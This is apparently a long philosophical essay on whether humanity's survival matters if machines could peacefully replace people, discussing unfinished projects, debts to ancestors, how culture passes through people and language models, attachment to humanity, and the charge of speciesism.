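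### Unfinished undertakings

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, partly because it has been exciting and partly because it includes "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He treated this as a personal preference, not a principle others had to accept. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes more recent attempts to base reasons for preventing extinction on the value of humanity's existence, and not only on how well future people would live.

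Bennett's remark suggests a reason for humanity to continue. People have begun many worthwhile projects that take longer than a lifetime, and much of their effort would be wasted if humanity ended now. An economist might object that past effort is no reason to continue, just as having paid for a dull film is no reason to sit through the rest of it. Velleman's examples suggest, in reply, that finishing something can redeem the effort that went into it, provided it was worth finishing.

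It is harder to say which undertakings count. Eradicating malaria has a finishing point, but playing music and bringing up children do not. If only tasks with a finishing point counted, the reason would lapse once people had completed them, and a generation that had cured every disease and settled every question in physics could stop having children without regret, which few people would accept. But if activities that never finish also count, humanity will leave something undone whenever it ends, whether in fifty years or a billion, so incompleteness can't explain why ending now would be especially bad. Bennett's reason therefore seems real but limited. It is a reason not to stop partway through a particular task, and if machines could finish that task, it may not be a reason against the replacement future at all.

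### Sacrifices for posterity

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that letting humanity die out would wrong our ancestors, even if everyone alive freely agreed to it. Many of our ancestors gave up their lives or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. On this view, the decision would wrong someone even though it overrides no living person's wishes and people who never exist cannot complain.

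Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future* (2022), a later reply to a critic, states the underlying principle, which they call the Unfinished Business Account. It applies when someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that this will enable a beneficiary to achieve a greater good. A beneficiary who then fails to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. They think of this as a kind of trust, in which accepting the benefit brings a duty to get as much value from it as possible. The principle also depends on the claim that the living can wrong the dead, which Feinberg defended.

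Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died freeing his country from an occupying army, and his compatriots and their children have since lived in freedom for eighty years, they have already had the benefit in one sense. Saying that they would waste it by having no more children requires counting the freedom of people who might otherwise be born, and assuming that creating people with good lives benefits them. Finneron-Burns thinks Kaczmarek and Beard have not justified that assumption. She also denies that we can be obliged to do something because it would make a sacrifice more worthwhile.

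She seems right about the obligation. If a couple work nights to put their daughter through medical school and she becomes a gardener, they may be disappointed, but the daughter has not wronged them. She would come closer to wronging them if she spent the money for her fees on alcohol. Gratitude can require people not to squander a gift, but it is much harder to see how gratitude could require them to get the most good out of the gift, let alone to have children they do not want.

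Even if we owe something to people in the past, what we owe depends on what they made their sacrifices for. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could be free did not die for the freedom of machines, but an astronomer who ruined her eyesight cataloguing stars might not mind whether people or machines used her catalogue.

### What extinction cannot undo

Some people conclude, more bleakly, that our efforts are pointless if humanity is going to end, because everything we have made will eventually decay. Trisel (2004) rejects this in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*. He agrees that the things we have made will vanish once nobody is there to preserve them, but argues that achievements are events, not things, and that nothing can undo an event that has happened. The disadvantage of an unalterable past, he says, is that we can't undo our wrongs either.

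This is a good answer to the claim that everything would be pointless. Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, and the children it spared grew up, whatever happens to humanity next. The woman who led the strike won her colleagues better pay even if everyone forgets her. But later events can change what an earlier event amounted to without changing the event itself. Workers who sink a stone pier into a river have built the first part of a bridge if others complete the crossing, but only an obstacle for boats if nobody does. Trisel's argument supports the value of what people have achieved, but much less the value of what they have only begun, so Bennett's regret remains.

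### Finished, cut off or carried on

A story can stop because it is finished, as a comedy does when the couple marry, or because something cuts it off, as when a novelist dies halfway through a chapter. It can also continue after all its original characters have gone, if new ones take up what they were doing. Arendt points out that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one for beginning something and one for carrying it through, and that one person might begin what many others finished, so a change of characters is not unusual. But MacIntyre says there are always limits on how a story can intelligibly continue, even though it can continue in many ways within them. Machines that cleared out the libraries and took up something unrelated would go beyond those limits and start a new story.

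The replacement future as described could fit any of these patterns, and probably fits several at once, because humanity has more than one story. Machines might continue physics from where people left off. Medical research would lose its purpose. A family that had hoped for grandchildren would have its story cut short, even if the replacement were peaceful.

Human history might also become an early episode in a longer history of machines. MacIntyre gives the tragic life of Mary Stuart, which is part of the story of Elizabeth I's reign, as one example of a story inside another. Elizabeth had Mary beheaded in 1587 and reigned for another sixteen years. The larger story went on, but Mary's was still a tragedy. People who are told that "the story continues" after humanity might reasonably ask whose story it is.

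Arendt would also ask whether the newcomers were characters. She wrote that deeds without speech would leave us with "performing robots", because nobody would identify themselves as the doer and announce what they intended. Machines can now produce such announcements, but people still dispute whether anyone is making them.

The answer depends only partly on who tells the story. Machine historians might describe the end of humanity as a graceful retirement, and the last people might describe it as a surrender. MacIntyre observes that medieval monks wrote Becket's life as that of a saint, an Icelandic author wrote it as a saga, and the historian David Knowles wrote it as a tragedy. He thinks Knowles was right, but even readers who disagree about Becket can accept that a storyteller can be mistaken. Where a story ends is more open to disagreement, and MacIntyre mentions several possible dates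 for the end of the Roman republic. But whether people agreed to make way for machines, and whether the machines knew what they were continuing, would be matters of fact even if machines retold the story differently.

Whether anyone hears the story matters to people who want successors to think about them, but it cannot change whether people finished what they began.

### A cathedral

Builders began Cologne cathedral in 1248. They had finished the choir by 1322, and the clergy held services there, but work stopped in the sixteenth century, leaving a crane on top of an unfinished tower. For about three hundred years the project seemed to have been cut off. Then in 1842 the Protestant king of Prussia laid a new foundation stone for this Catholic church. Builders completed it in 1880, following a medieval drawing of the west front and using iron for the roof. Many of them cared as much about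 German unity as about religion, yet hardly anyone thinks they built a different cathedral. It seems that successors can continue a story without sharing all the beliefs of the people who came before them.

Suppose instead that the stump had stood for several more centuries and machines had then finished the church from the same drawing. If people still worshipped there, as they could in the dependent future, a mason who died in 1300 would have most of what he could have hoped for, since he always expected strangers to complete the work. If he particularly wanted his own descendants to do it, that wish would be unfulfilled. The people of Cologne would also have lost the satisfaction of finishing it themselves.

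Now suppose the people have gone. The machines complete the towers and ring the bells on Sundays, but nobody comes. If the mason was building a place for his neighbours' descendants to marry and bury their dead, his project has failed, although the building is perfect. If he was building for the glory of God, he might think that an empty church still served its purpose and was far better than a ruin.

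It would also matter why the machines finished the cathedral. If they had read what the builders hoped for and thought those hopes worth honouring, they would have a fair claim to be continuing the builders' story. If they finished it only because it was on a list of incomplete structures, they would not be continuing anything the mason cared about. If they also prayed there, he would probably have wanted the church to judge whether their prayers counted.

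None of these endings changes what had already happened in the choir. People worshipped there for more than five centuries before anyone finished the towers, and their worship had a purpose apart from completing the building.

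## Whether machines could carry on a culture

Building work at Cologne Cathedral stopped for about three centuries, but the people who worshipped in its choir during that time still kept up a tradition. Scheffler defines traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond the lifetime of any one person or generation. A tradition can usually do more for a value than an individual can, and its members can think of themselves as "custodians" of something that will one day belong to others. This connects them to people they will never meet but whose values they expect to share. They can also feel that earlier people handed those values down to them.

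Taken literally, "human practices" excludes machines that continue a tradition by themselves. But elsewhere in the lectures Scheffler leaves open whether nonhuman persons who took up our traditions could matter to us the way human successors do, so he probably didn't choose the word "human" to settle the question. A more useful question is what people do for a tradition, and how much of it a machine could do.

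### Storing, practising and caring

People have rebuilt the main shrine at Ise in Japan about every twenty years, with some interruptions, since the seventh century. Drawings and measurements record its design. Each rebuilding keeps the carpentry in practice and lets older carpenters train younger ones. The shrine's custodians raise the money, plant cypress trees that will not be ready for two centuries, and would object if anyone proposed letting the custom lapse.

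Storing, practising and caring often go together, but they don't have to. Clay tablets have stored texts in the Cretan script Linear A for about 3,500 years, though nobody can read them. Children practise skipping rhymes without thinking about preserving them, and a museum curator can care for a lute she can't play.

A machine can store a culture, at least while something keeps the machine running. Whether it could also practise or care for a culture depends partly on how it acquires that culture.

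### How culture passes from one person to another

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as socially acquired information that can affect what people do. People acquire it by watching others or being taught. Watching is less reliable, because a learner may misread what she sees and pass on the mistake. A practice is more likely to be lost when few people share it.

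As Cosma Shalizi (2025) points out, culture passes from one mind to another only through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and the learner has to work out the rest. People also choose what to pass on. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to retell a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". They turned the canoes into boats and tended to leave out the ghosts.

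A language model learns from outward forms alone, mostly text. Training leaves it with a compressed record of how people write, which it can use to produce new sentences. Developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers.

This method misses whatever nobody has recorded, which may include how a baker tells by touch that the dough is ready. It also favours large cultures over small ones. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, observe that models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that if people in small communities let a model correct their writing, the writing could gradually lose what makes it distinctive.

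### A technology or a participant

Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know, and argue that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. A market price summarizes many facts about supply and demand that buyers don't need to understand, and a model summarizes a great deal of writing in a similar way. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi repeat that users are mistaken if they feel they are dealing only with a machine, because models create social relations between users and the people who wrote the training texts.

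If this is right, a model could help people carry on a culture but could not do it without them, any more than a printing press could. Farrell and colleagues think such technologies work only because individual people form new beliefs and values, and that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". In the replacement future, where humanity ends peacefully and machines carry on, models of this kind would have no new human writing to summarize.

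Brinkmann and colleagues describe cultural change as an evolutionary process in which people produce variants, pass them on and select among them, and argue that machines now affect all three steps. Their best example of a machine producing something new is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would have chosen its 37th move in the second game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, rediscovered strategies that people had used for centuries, and then went beyond them. Professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Players copied some of the machine's moves and also began to invent moves unlike those of the machine or earlier players.

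People do not always keep what they learn from machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* summarizes a 2022 experiment in which people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solution to a problem, but later learners did not adopt it. But *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that machine strategies can last in human groups under conditions that include people being able to learn the strategy, teach it, and see that it works better.

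The Go example shows that machines can do more than repeat what people have done. It is weaker evidence that language models are innovators, because AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, whereas language models, as Brinkmann and colleagues point out, mainly learn to reproduce human culture. But that difference has shrunk as developers have built agents on top of language models and trained them by trial and error too. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle form its own goals and revise its own beliefs. They claimed that the systems of early 2025 were very far from doing so, but that claim looks much less secure for current systems.

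Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, accept parts of both accounts. They call AI a mirror of culture, because researchers can use it to measure what a society thinks, and an engine of culture, because the same models now act within that society and change it. This seems a fair description, but a technology can change a culture without caring about it or looking after it, as the stirrup changed travel and warfare.

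### Stories passed down a line

Researchers usually study retelling with a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and researchers track which information is kept. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people in these chains tend to keep negative information better than positive, social better than nonsocial, and information that fits a stereotype better than information that conflicts with it.

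In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT the stories from five such studies. The model summarized each story, then its own summary, and then the summary of that. They ran five chains for each study, with three steps in each, which *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes as standard for experiments with people. The model's biases largely matched the human ones. In a story about a flight to Australia, it was more likely to keep the neighbour with a nasty cold than the upgrade to business class. When a man took an old woman's bag, possibly to help her, the summaries mostly made him a thief.

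The model differed from people in small ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. From the first step, it also kept details that fit stereotypes better than details that broke them, whereas people had at first done the reverse. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people's tendencies come from attention and memory as well as from what they choose to tell, while a model's can come only from its training.

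Later experiments used much longer chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran six models for fifty steps on twenty texts written by people, telling them to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They wanted to know whether different texts would end up alike, so they compared the starting and final values of properties such as length and positivity with a straight line:

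final value = I + s × starting value

The texts remain as different as they were if s is 1, and all end at the same place if s is 0. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity. A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.3, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.7. Both have moved towards 0.5, which is I/(1 − s) and is called an attractor. Perez and colleagues found that the pull was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for a text's abusiveness than for its length.

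In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains of a hundred steps. In their first study, each copy of the model received a short news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and had to share the important parts with the next. On average, about 9 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first twenty steps. The city's name always survived. The quotations usually disappeared, as did a councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise.

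Differences in tone faded too. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners began with confidence levels from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale, and all ended near 4.4. Strong emotions also became milder, especially morally charged negative ones. This is consistent with the 2023 finding that a model favours bad news, because a retelling can keep the bad news and lose the anger. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

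A computer can copy the article perfectly a million times. The details disappeared because the instruction asked for the important parts without saying what was important. The human experiments have a similar limitation, since strangers paid to retell a story about a flight have no reason to protect it. People who care about a text can be very exact. For many centuries, Indian priests preserved the Vedas by memory, learning to recite the words in several different orders so that mistakes would show up. These experiments therefore measure what happens to a story that no one has reason to protect, and we can't infer from them how a machine would treat a story it did have reason to protect.

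### Whether the stories grow alike

A culture also needs variety. A folk song may exist in dozens of versions, and a singer who adds a verse hopes it isn't the one everyone else would have added. Much recent research suggests that AI reduces this variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from an AI made individual writers' stories more creative, according to readers, but also more alike.

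Li and colleagues studied where a human contribution helps most in writing a short story. They divided the work into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, then gave each stage to a different person or to a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But human stories written from the same prompt differed more in meaning, scoring 0.53 on a measure of this variety, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. Two separate sequences of AI copies produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. People were more likely to drop or transform parts of a story, whereas the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated. When a person wrote only the plan and the model did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and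 more varied.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that began with a story about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. Groups made up of people, copies of GPT-4o or a mixture of the two elaborated on their neighbours' versions for 25 rounds. The all-human groups' stories still had John, the cat and the keys at the end. The all-AI groups dropped these elements and drifted towards dreams and the cosmos. The AI stories were more varied than the human ones on average but became less varied over time, and by the end the mixed groups' stories were the most varied.

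The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shiiku and colleagues measured variety by the words used, not by meaning, and they started everyone from a single story, so people who stayed close to it inevitably produced similar stories. The participants' loyalty to John may have been a way to save effort rather than a kind of custodianship.

Both studies also compare many different people with one model run many times. Twenty-four stories by the same novelist would probably resemble each other too. GPT-4 Turbo was an old model by 2026, and a society of machines with different training and histories might produce more varied stories. Farrell and colleagues similarly propose letting models with different perspectives argue with each other. For now, these results give us much more reason to worry about a culture that depends on a few models than to think that machine culture must be uniform.

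### A language without speakers

Suppose the last speaker of a small language dies. She has left hundreds of hours of recordings, and linguists have compiled a grammar and a dictionary. In her last years she helped train a model that writes the language fluently, and she rarely found mistakes in its writing.

The model stores the language well, and it is better than a dictionary in one respect, because it can answer a learner's questions and correct her sentences. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have already used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But no living person can catch this model's mistakes. If its developers replace it with a new version that fills a gap in the vocabulary with a pattern borrowed from Spanish, nobody will be able to say with authority that the old woman would never have spoken that way.

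It is harder to say whether anyone still practises the language. The model produces new sentences in it, which a recording cannot do. But people use a language to greet neighbours, scold children and make promises, and these uses also change it. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on the linguist Rudi Keller's view that language change is the unintended result of things speakers do on purpose, and adds that machine-generated text now influences it too. If the model only answers a researcher's occasional query, hardly anyone is doing anything with the language, so it is about as alive as Latin would be if people used it only for mottoes.

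Several models could write to one another in the language, and it would then start to change again. Change alone would not show that they had lost it, since human learners change languages too. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each person learned a miniature language from the previous learner's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, even though each learner had only a slight tendency to remove it. How the models used the language would matter more than whether it changed. They would have a reasonable claim to be practising it if they used it to settle disagreements or make plans together, but not if they exchanged sample sentences because they were programmed to.

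So far in the story, the language has no custodian. The model writes it when asked, and would write Portuguese if asked for that instead. If the company shut the model down to save money, any objection would have to come from a person. A machine could behave more like a custodian by checking new versions against the recordings, looking for learners without being told to, and resisting changes that made the language easier but less like the original. But on Scheffler's account, valuing something also involves feelings about what happens to it. A machine that felt nothing could do a custodian's work, perhaps more reliably than people do, without valuing the language in his full sense.

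How much of this matters depends on why somebody cared about the language. A linguist who wanted evidence of its unusual verbs has nearly everything she needs. The last speaker may have wanted people to go on hearing her songs, and the model could help with that as long as people want to listen. If she hoped that her grandchildren would tell their own children off in the same words her mother had used, the model has not fulfilled that wish. Scheffler describes a relation to the future in which a person can imagine a world where she would still be at home. The model does not give the speaker that relation unless there is somebody in that world to talk to.

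Her granddaughter, who never learned the language, is in a better position. She can learn it from the model and feel that she has inherited it, and if she raises a child in it, the language will have a speaker again. People have revived languages from much poorer materials. Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had gone without speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began to revive it in the 1990s, using documents that included a Bible printed in 1663. Baird's daughter grew up speaking it. The documents had preserved the language, but it took people who cared about it to bring it back into use.

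The granddaughter could do the same in the dependent future, where people live on but machines make the decisions, if she still saw a point in it. In the replacement future, only the machines could keep the language in use. If they cared about it and had things to say to each other in it, the last speaker might well prefer that to no one using it. But if her language had a special form of address for a mother's brother, the machines could use it correctly in every story they told and still have no uncles of their own to address.

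## Attachment to humanity, and the charge that it is prejudice

A parent who wants descendants, a novelist who wants readers and a grandmother who wants her grandchildren to speak her language all want something of their own to continue. People may also care about humanity as a whole, including the billions of strangers who will never read the book or speak the language. That would be an attachment-based reason to want humanity to continue, one that comes from already loving or valuing something rather than from the total good it adds to the world. Critics think attachment to humanity is a prejudice, much like favouring one's own race.

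### Scheffler's four reasons

In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about the people who come after us. Reasons of interest come from his earlier argument that many of our activities would lose value without later people, which gives us a stake in their existence. Reasons of love come from loving humanity itself, since anyone who loves something dreads its destruction. Reasons of valuation come from other things we value that would disappear with us, such as beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence, since later people need us to leave them a liveable world and we need them for our activities to keep their value.

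He offers these as an alternative to the broadly utilitarian approach, on which everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live. Hilary Greaves, who defends that approach, considers ten thousand trillion a fairly conservative estimate of the number of people still to come. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million saves about a billion lives in expectation.

Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found a real alternative. She argues that his categories overlap, because loving humanity is one case of valuing something, and reciprocity adds little to interest. If reasons of interest are selfish, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much weight beside the happiness of so many people. Scheffler denies that they are selfish and says we have an interest in later people partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest is then not a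 separate reason. She also objects that love and valuation only describe our attitudes. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations learns only that we do, and can still ask why we should love humanity.

She seems right about interest, but her complaint about love would also count against the reasons friendship gives us. People who value a friendship have reasons to help that friend which they don't have to help an equally deserving stranger, and few would call this a mere fact about their psychology. These reasons can lapse if the friend turns out to be cruel, so they depend on whether the friend is worth caring about, and Scheffler's argument likewise depends on humanity being worth loving.

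On the utilitarian approach, only welfare counts, so machines with equally good lives would fully make up for the loss of people. Anyone who thinks something would still be missing needs a reason more like Scheffler's.

### What there is to love

Loving humanity is different from loving everybody, which hardly anyone does. Finneron-Burns observes that "humanity" often seems to mean "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". In a paper on Scheffler's book, R. Jay Wallace argues that the humanity we love is a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, not just a biological species. He thinks people who love humanity will care about future generations, but he denies that this love is a direct concern for individual future people. Similarly, a football supporter wants the club to have good players in fifty years without yet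 caring about any of them.

Wallace explains why the survival of the species might not be enough. He considers Nietzsche's worry that a society could meet everyone's basic needs and yet be hostile to real cultural achievement. He also sees reason to worry about plans to improve human nature, because achievements in art, science and sport depend on the limits of our biology, and removing those limits could take away the value of those activities.

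It is less clear whether, on his account, machines would inherit this love by carrying on the cultural meanings that make humanity lovable. A man who loves his wife for her wit does not stop loving her when he meets someone wittier. Similarly, the meanings could explain why humanity deserves love even if the love is for the species that created them.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He contrasts this with the idea that we should preserve humanity to maximize the number of happy lives. In his view, well-being has value only on the condition that somebody exists to have it. Suppose Ann has a well-being level of 5 and Bob has 3 in one outcome, while in another Ann has 5 and Carol, who exists instead of Bob, also has 5. The second outcome is better because the people in it do better, but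 it doesn't follow that adding a third happy person would improve either outcome.

Frick thinks the right response to some valuable things is to protect them, not to produce as many as possible. Someone who values an endangered language wants it to survive, and inventing two new languages would be no substitute. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to him that we savour some valuable things, such as a concert, without wanting them to last forever. We cherish others, such as a person or a species, and want them to survive. Frick thinks humanity is something to cherish. Someone who sees human history as a story with a natural ending might think humanity is more like the concert.

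Frick leaves open how strong these reasons are and exactly what they require. They don't favour humans exclusively, because a society of conscious machines might have final value too. His argument would then support protecting both, which is still a reason against replacing one with the other.

### Keeping what exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Scheffler also accepts this conservatism about value. Suppose the world contains 100 units of value, and we could either add something worth 5 without destroying anything, or destroy something worth 5 and add something worth 10. Both choices leave 105 units, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Cohen prefers the first. He calls this an expensive taste, since keeping valuable things can leave less value overall.

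Cohen argues that we can value a thing beyond the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us. Any human being can value humanity in both ways. But Cohen accepts this bias only within limits, so it would count against replacing humanity without forbidding it. The bias might justify refusing a slightly better machine society, but leave us unsure about one a thousand times better.

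A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) objects that love distorts our preferences. We wouldn't want a world in which we had better relationships with completely different people. The post describes this preference as fortunate but probably not strictly rational, and argues that there is no reason to turn it into a principle covering things we have no personal connection with. The objection is weaker for humanity, since everyone considering the question has a connection to humanity.

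Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on attachment. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and losing those things hurts. That is a good reason not to replace humanity while people would mind, but the reason would disappear if several generations of comfortable neglect left the last people indifferent. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. They could then agree that a new society of machines would lack something humanity has, though enough happiness might still outweigh that loss.

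Cohen's view also allows more change than it may seem to. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) find no sweeping objection to enhancement in his view, and think it may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable about people.

### The reversal test

In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect people who favour the present state of things merely because it is the present state. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, we can ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they need to explain why the present level is best. There may be an explanation, such as the risks of change, but without one we have reason to suspect bias.

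They also describe a second version. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors offset it with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were before unless they undo the treatment. Someone who wouldn't undo it apparently objects only to change, not to greater intelligence.

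One could apply the same test to replacing humans with machines. If conscious machines had always lived on Earth and had loved ones, songs and unfinished cathedrals, most of us would probably reject a proposal to replace them with humans. If we also refuse to replace humans with machines, our reason can't be that we think a human world is better.

Cohen could accept all of this. His view implies that we should keep whichever valuable society exists, so the test reveals his preference without showing that it is mistaken. Jacob Nebel (2015) similarly argues that status quo bias can sometimes be fully rational. The test works much better against people who claim that any machine civilization would be worse than ours, because they have to say what makes it worse. It also shows that conservatism supports preserving humans only while they already exist, and that it supports preserving machines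 too once there are machines worth valuing.

### The charge of speciesism

In April 2026 Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland, California, how he came to help found OpenAI, the AI company he was suing. According to Fortune (2026), he traced this to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk saying that Page objected to his putting humanity's survival above AI's. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the word as caring more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, recalls Page accusing Musk of treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

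Richard Ryder coined the term "speciesism" around 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Ignoring a conscious machine's pain because the machine is made of silicon would be a similar bias. Wanting humanity to survive is different, because it need not involve discounting anybody's interests. A couple who have a baby, for example, do no injustice to a machine that nobody has built. Conflicts arise once conscious machines exist and people would have to give something up for them.

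Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to similar interests, whoever has them. In an example from Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Hugh the human gets as much out of listening to Chopin as Pete the pig gets out of wallowing in mud, so both interests should count equally.

Shelly Kagan objects that "like" is ambiguous in Singer's principle. If it means equally large, the principle conflicts with the common belief that an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than a guilty one's. If it means alike in every morally relevant way, Singer has assumed that species is irrelevant. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan misconstrues both the argument and the principle. He also says that the principle allows punishment because punishment deters crime. But as Jaquet points out, Kagan's example concerns how much deserved suffering matters, not whether punishment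 is useful.

Kagan thinks most of us favour persons rather than our own species. His example, as reported by the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, is Superman, who isn't human but whom nobody considers less important. Kagan also tentatively gives special status to beings that could have been persons. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* argues that this addition either covers very few beings or has implausible implications about abortion and some animals. With or without the addition, Kagan's view offers no reason to rank humans above machines that are persons, such as a machine with a mind like Superman's.

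Jaquet thinks speciesism is wrong because species, like skin colour, is a merely biological property. He also mentions a milder view, called indexical speciesism, which holds that humans have no higher status than anyone else but owe one another special consideration, as parents do their children. Someone attached to humanity needs only this milder view.

### Williams's visitors

Bernard Williams defends a similar attachment to humanity in "The Human Prejudice". As Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams thinks critics wrongly assume that anyone who favours humans must believe humans are important to the universe. He argues that nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view, and that humans are more important to us.

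Williams thinks the critics are in no better position. If they say that rationality or self-awareness matters because we value it, we can reply that we value being human too. If they say that the world is better for containing rational beings, they are imagining that our favourite properties are "being cheered on by the universe". *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of course notes, questions this last step because a person can judge from a human point of view that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, without appealing to any cosmic scale of value. That seems right. If so, Williams has shown that people can favour humans without making a mistake, but not that impartial concern for others rests on a mistake.

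Williams then imagines visitors from space who are wiser and more benevolent than we are. They conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that the universe would be better without them, or without us. He suspects that philosophers who reject species loyalty would collaborate with the visitors, because by their own standards resisting would be another selfish prejudice. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts his view that the only question left is which side you are on. He compares those who resist to a group defending its culture against absorption by another.

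Singer answered that people usually ask "Whose side are you on?" in wartime, to make doubters look like traitors. He said he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but said that if this were so, we should not let loyalty to our species stop us from accepting it.

People could justify resisting the visitors without any loyalty to the species, because killing people who want to live is wrong. *Gorgons Visit Earth* argues that a truly moral civilization would recognise this and leave us alone. The murderous version of the story therefore doesn't test Williams's idea very well. Grau points to a gentler version, in which the visitors painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. It would be harder still to object to a peaceful replacement without loyalty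 to the species. If the visitors merely persuaded everyone to stop having children, they would violate nobody's rights, and a person who still objected would have to appeal to something like attachment to humanity.

Julian Savulescu, another critic, calls species an arbitrary category. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon, and expects that we would hardly care. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the biological concept of species doesn't matter morally. In the everyday sense, our silicon neighbours would still be human, since they would have grown up, married and argued about politics alongside us. If so, Page's complaint about silicon and carbon doesn't apply to people who are attached to humanity in this everyday sense. The example is also a reason not to dismiss machines only because of what they are made of.

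Williams compares species loyalty to loyalty to a culture or an ethnic group, and he knew that such loyalties can produce lies and violence. The course notes raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams doesn't offer a general test, though he ends by saying that he finds much to loathe in human beings, but not "their sense of their ethical identity as a species".

### From a family to a species

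In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that a theory of value in which only biological humans count would be hard to justify. She objects to being replaced because of "a preference toward my own kind", and compares humanity to a family. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and she would not sterilize or kill them so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place.

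She doesn't insist that humans stay as they are. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next and gives birth to it, the way our ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over. She also agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

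One reader replied that we also have a hardwired urge to hurt our opponents, which we try to suppress. Another answered that some urges sabotage our other aims, whereas we can keep a preference for our own kind without giving up much. The first reader still objected that a world kept entirely for humans might exclude a great deal of joy in other beings. So the biological origin of Panickssery's preference can't justify it. She needs to endorse it on reflection, as most people endorse their love for their families.

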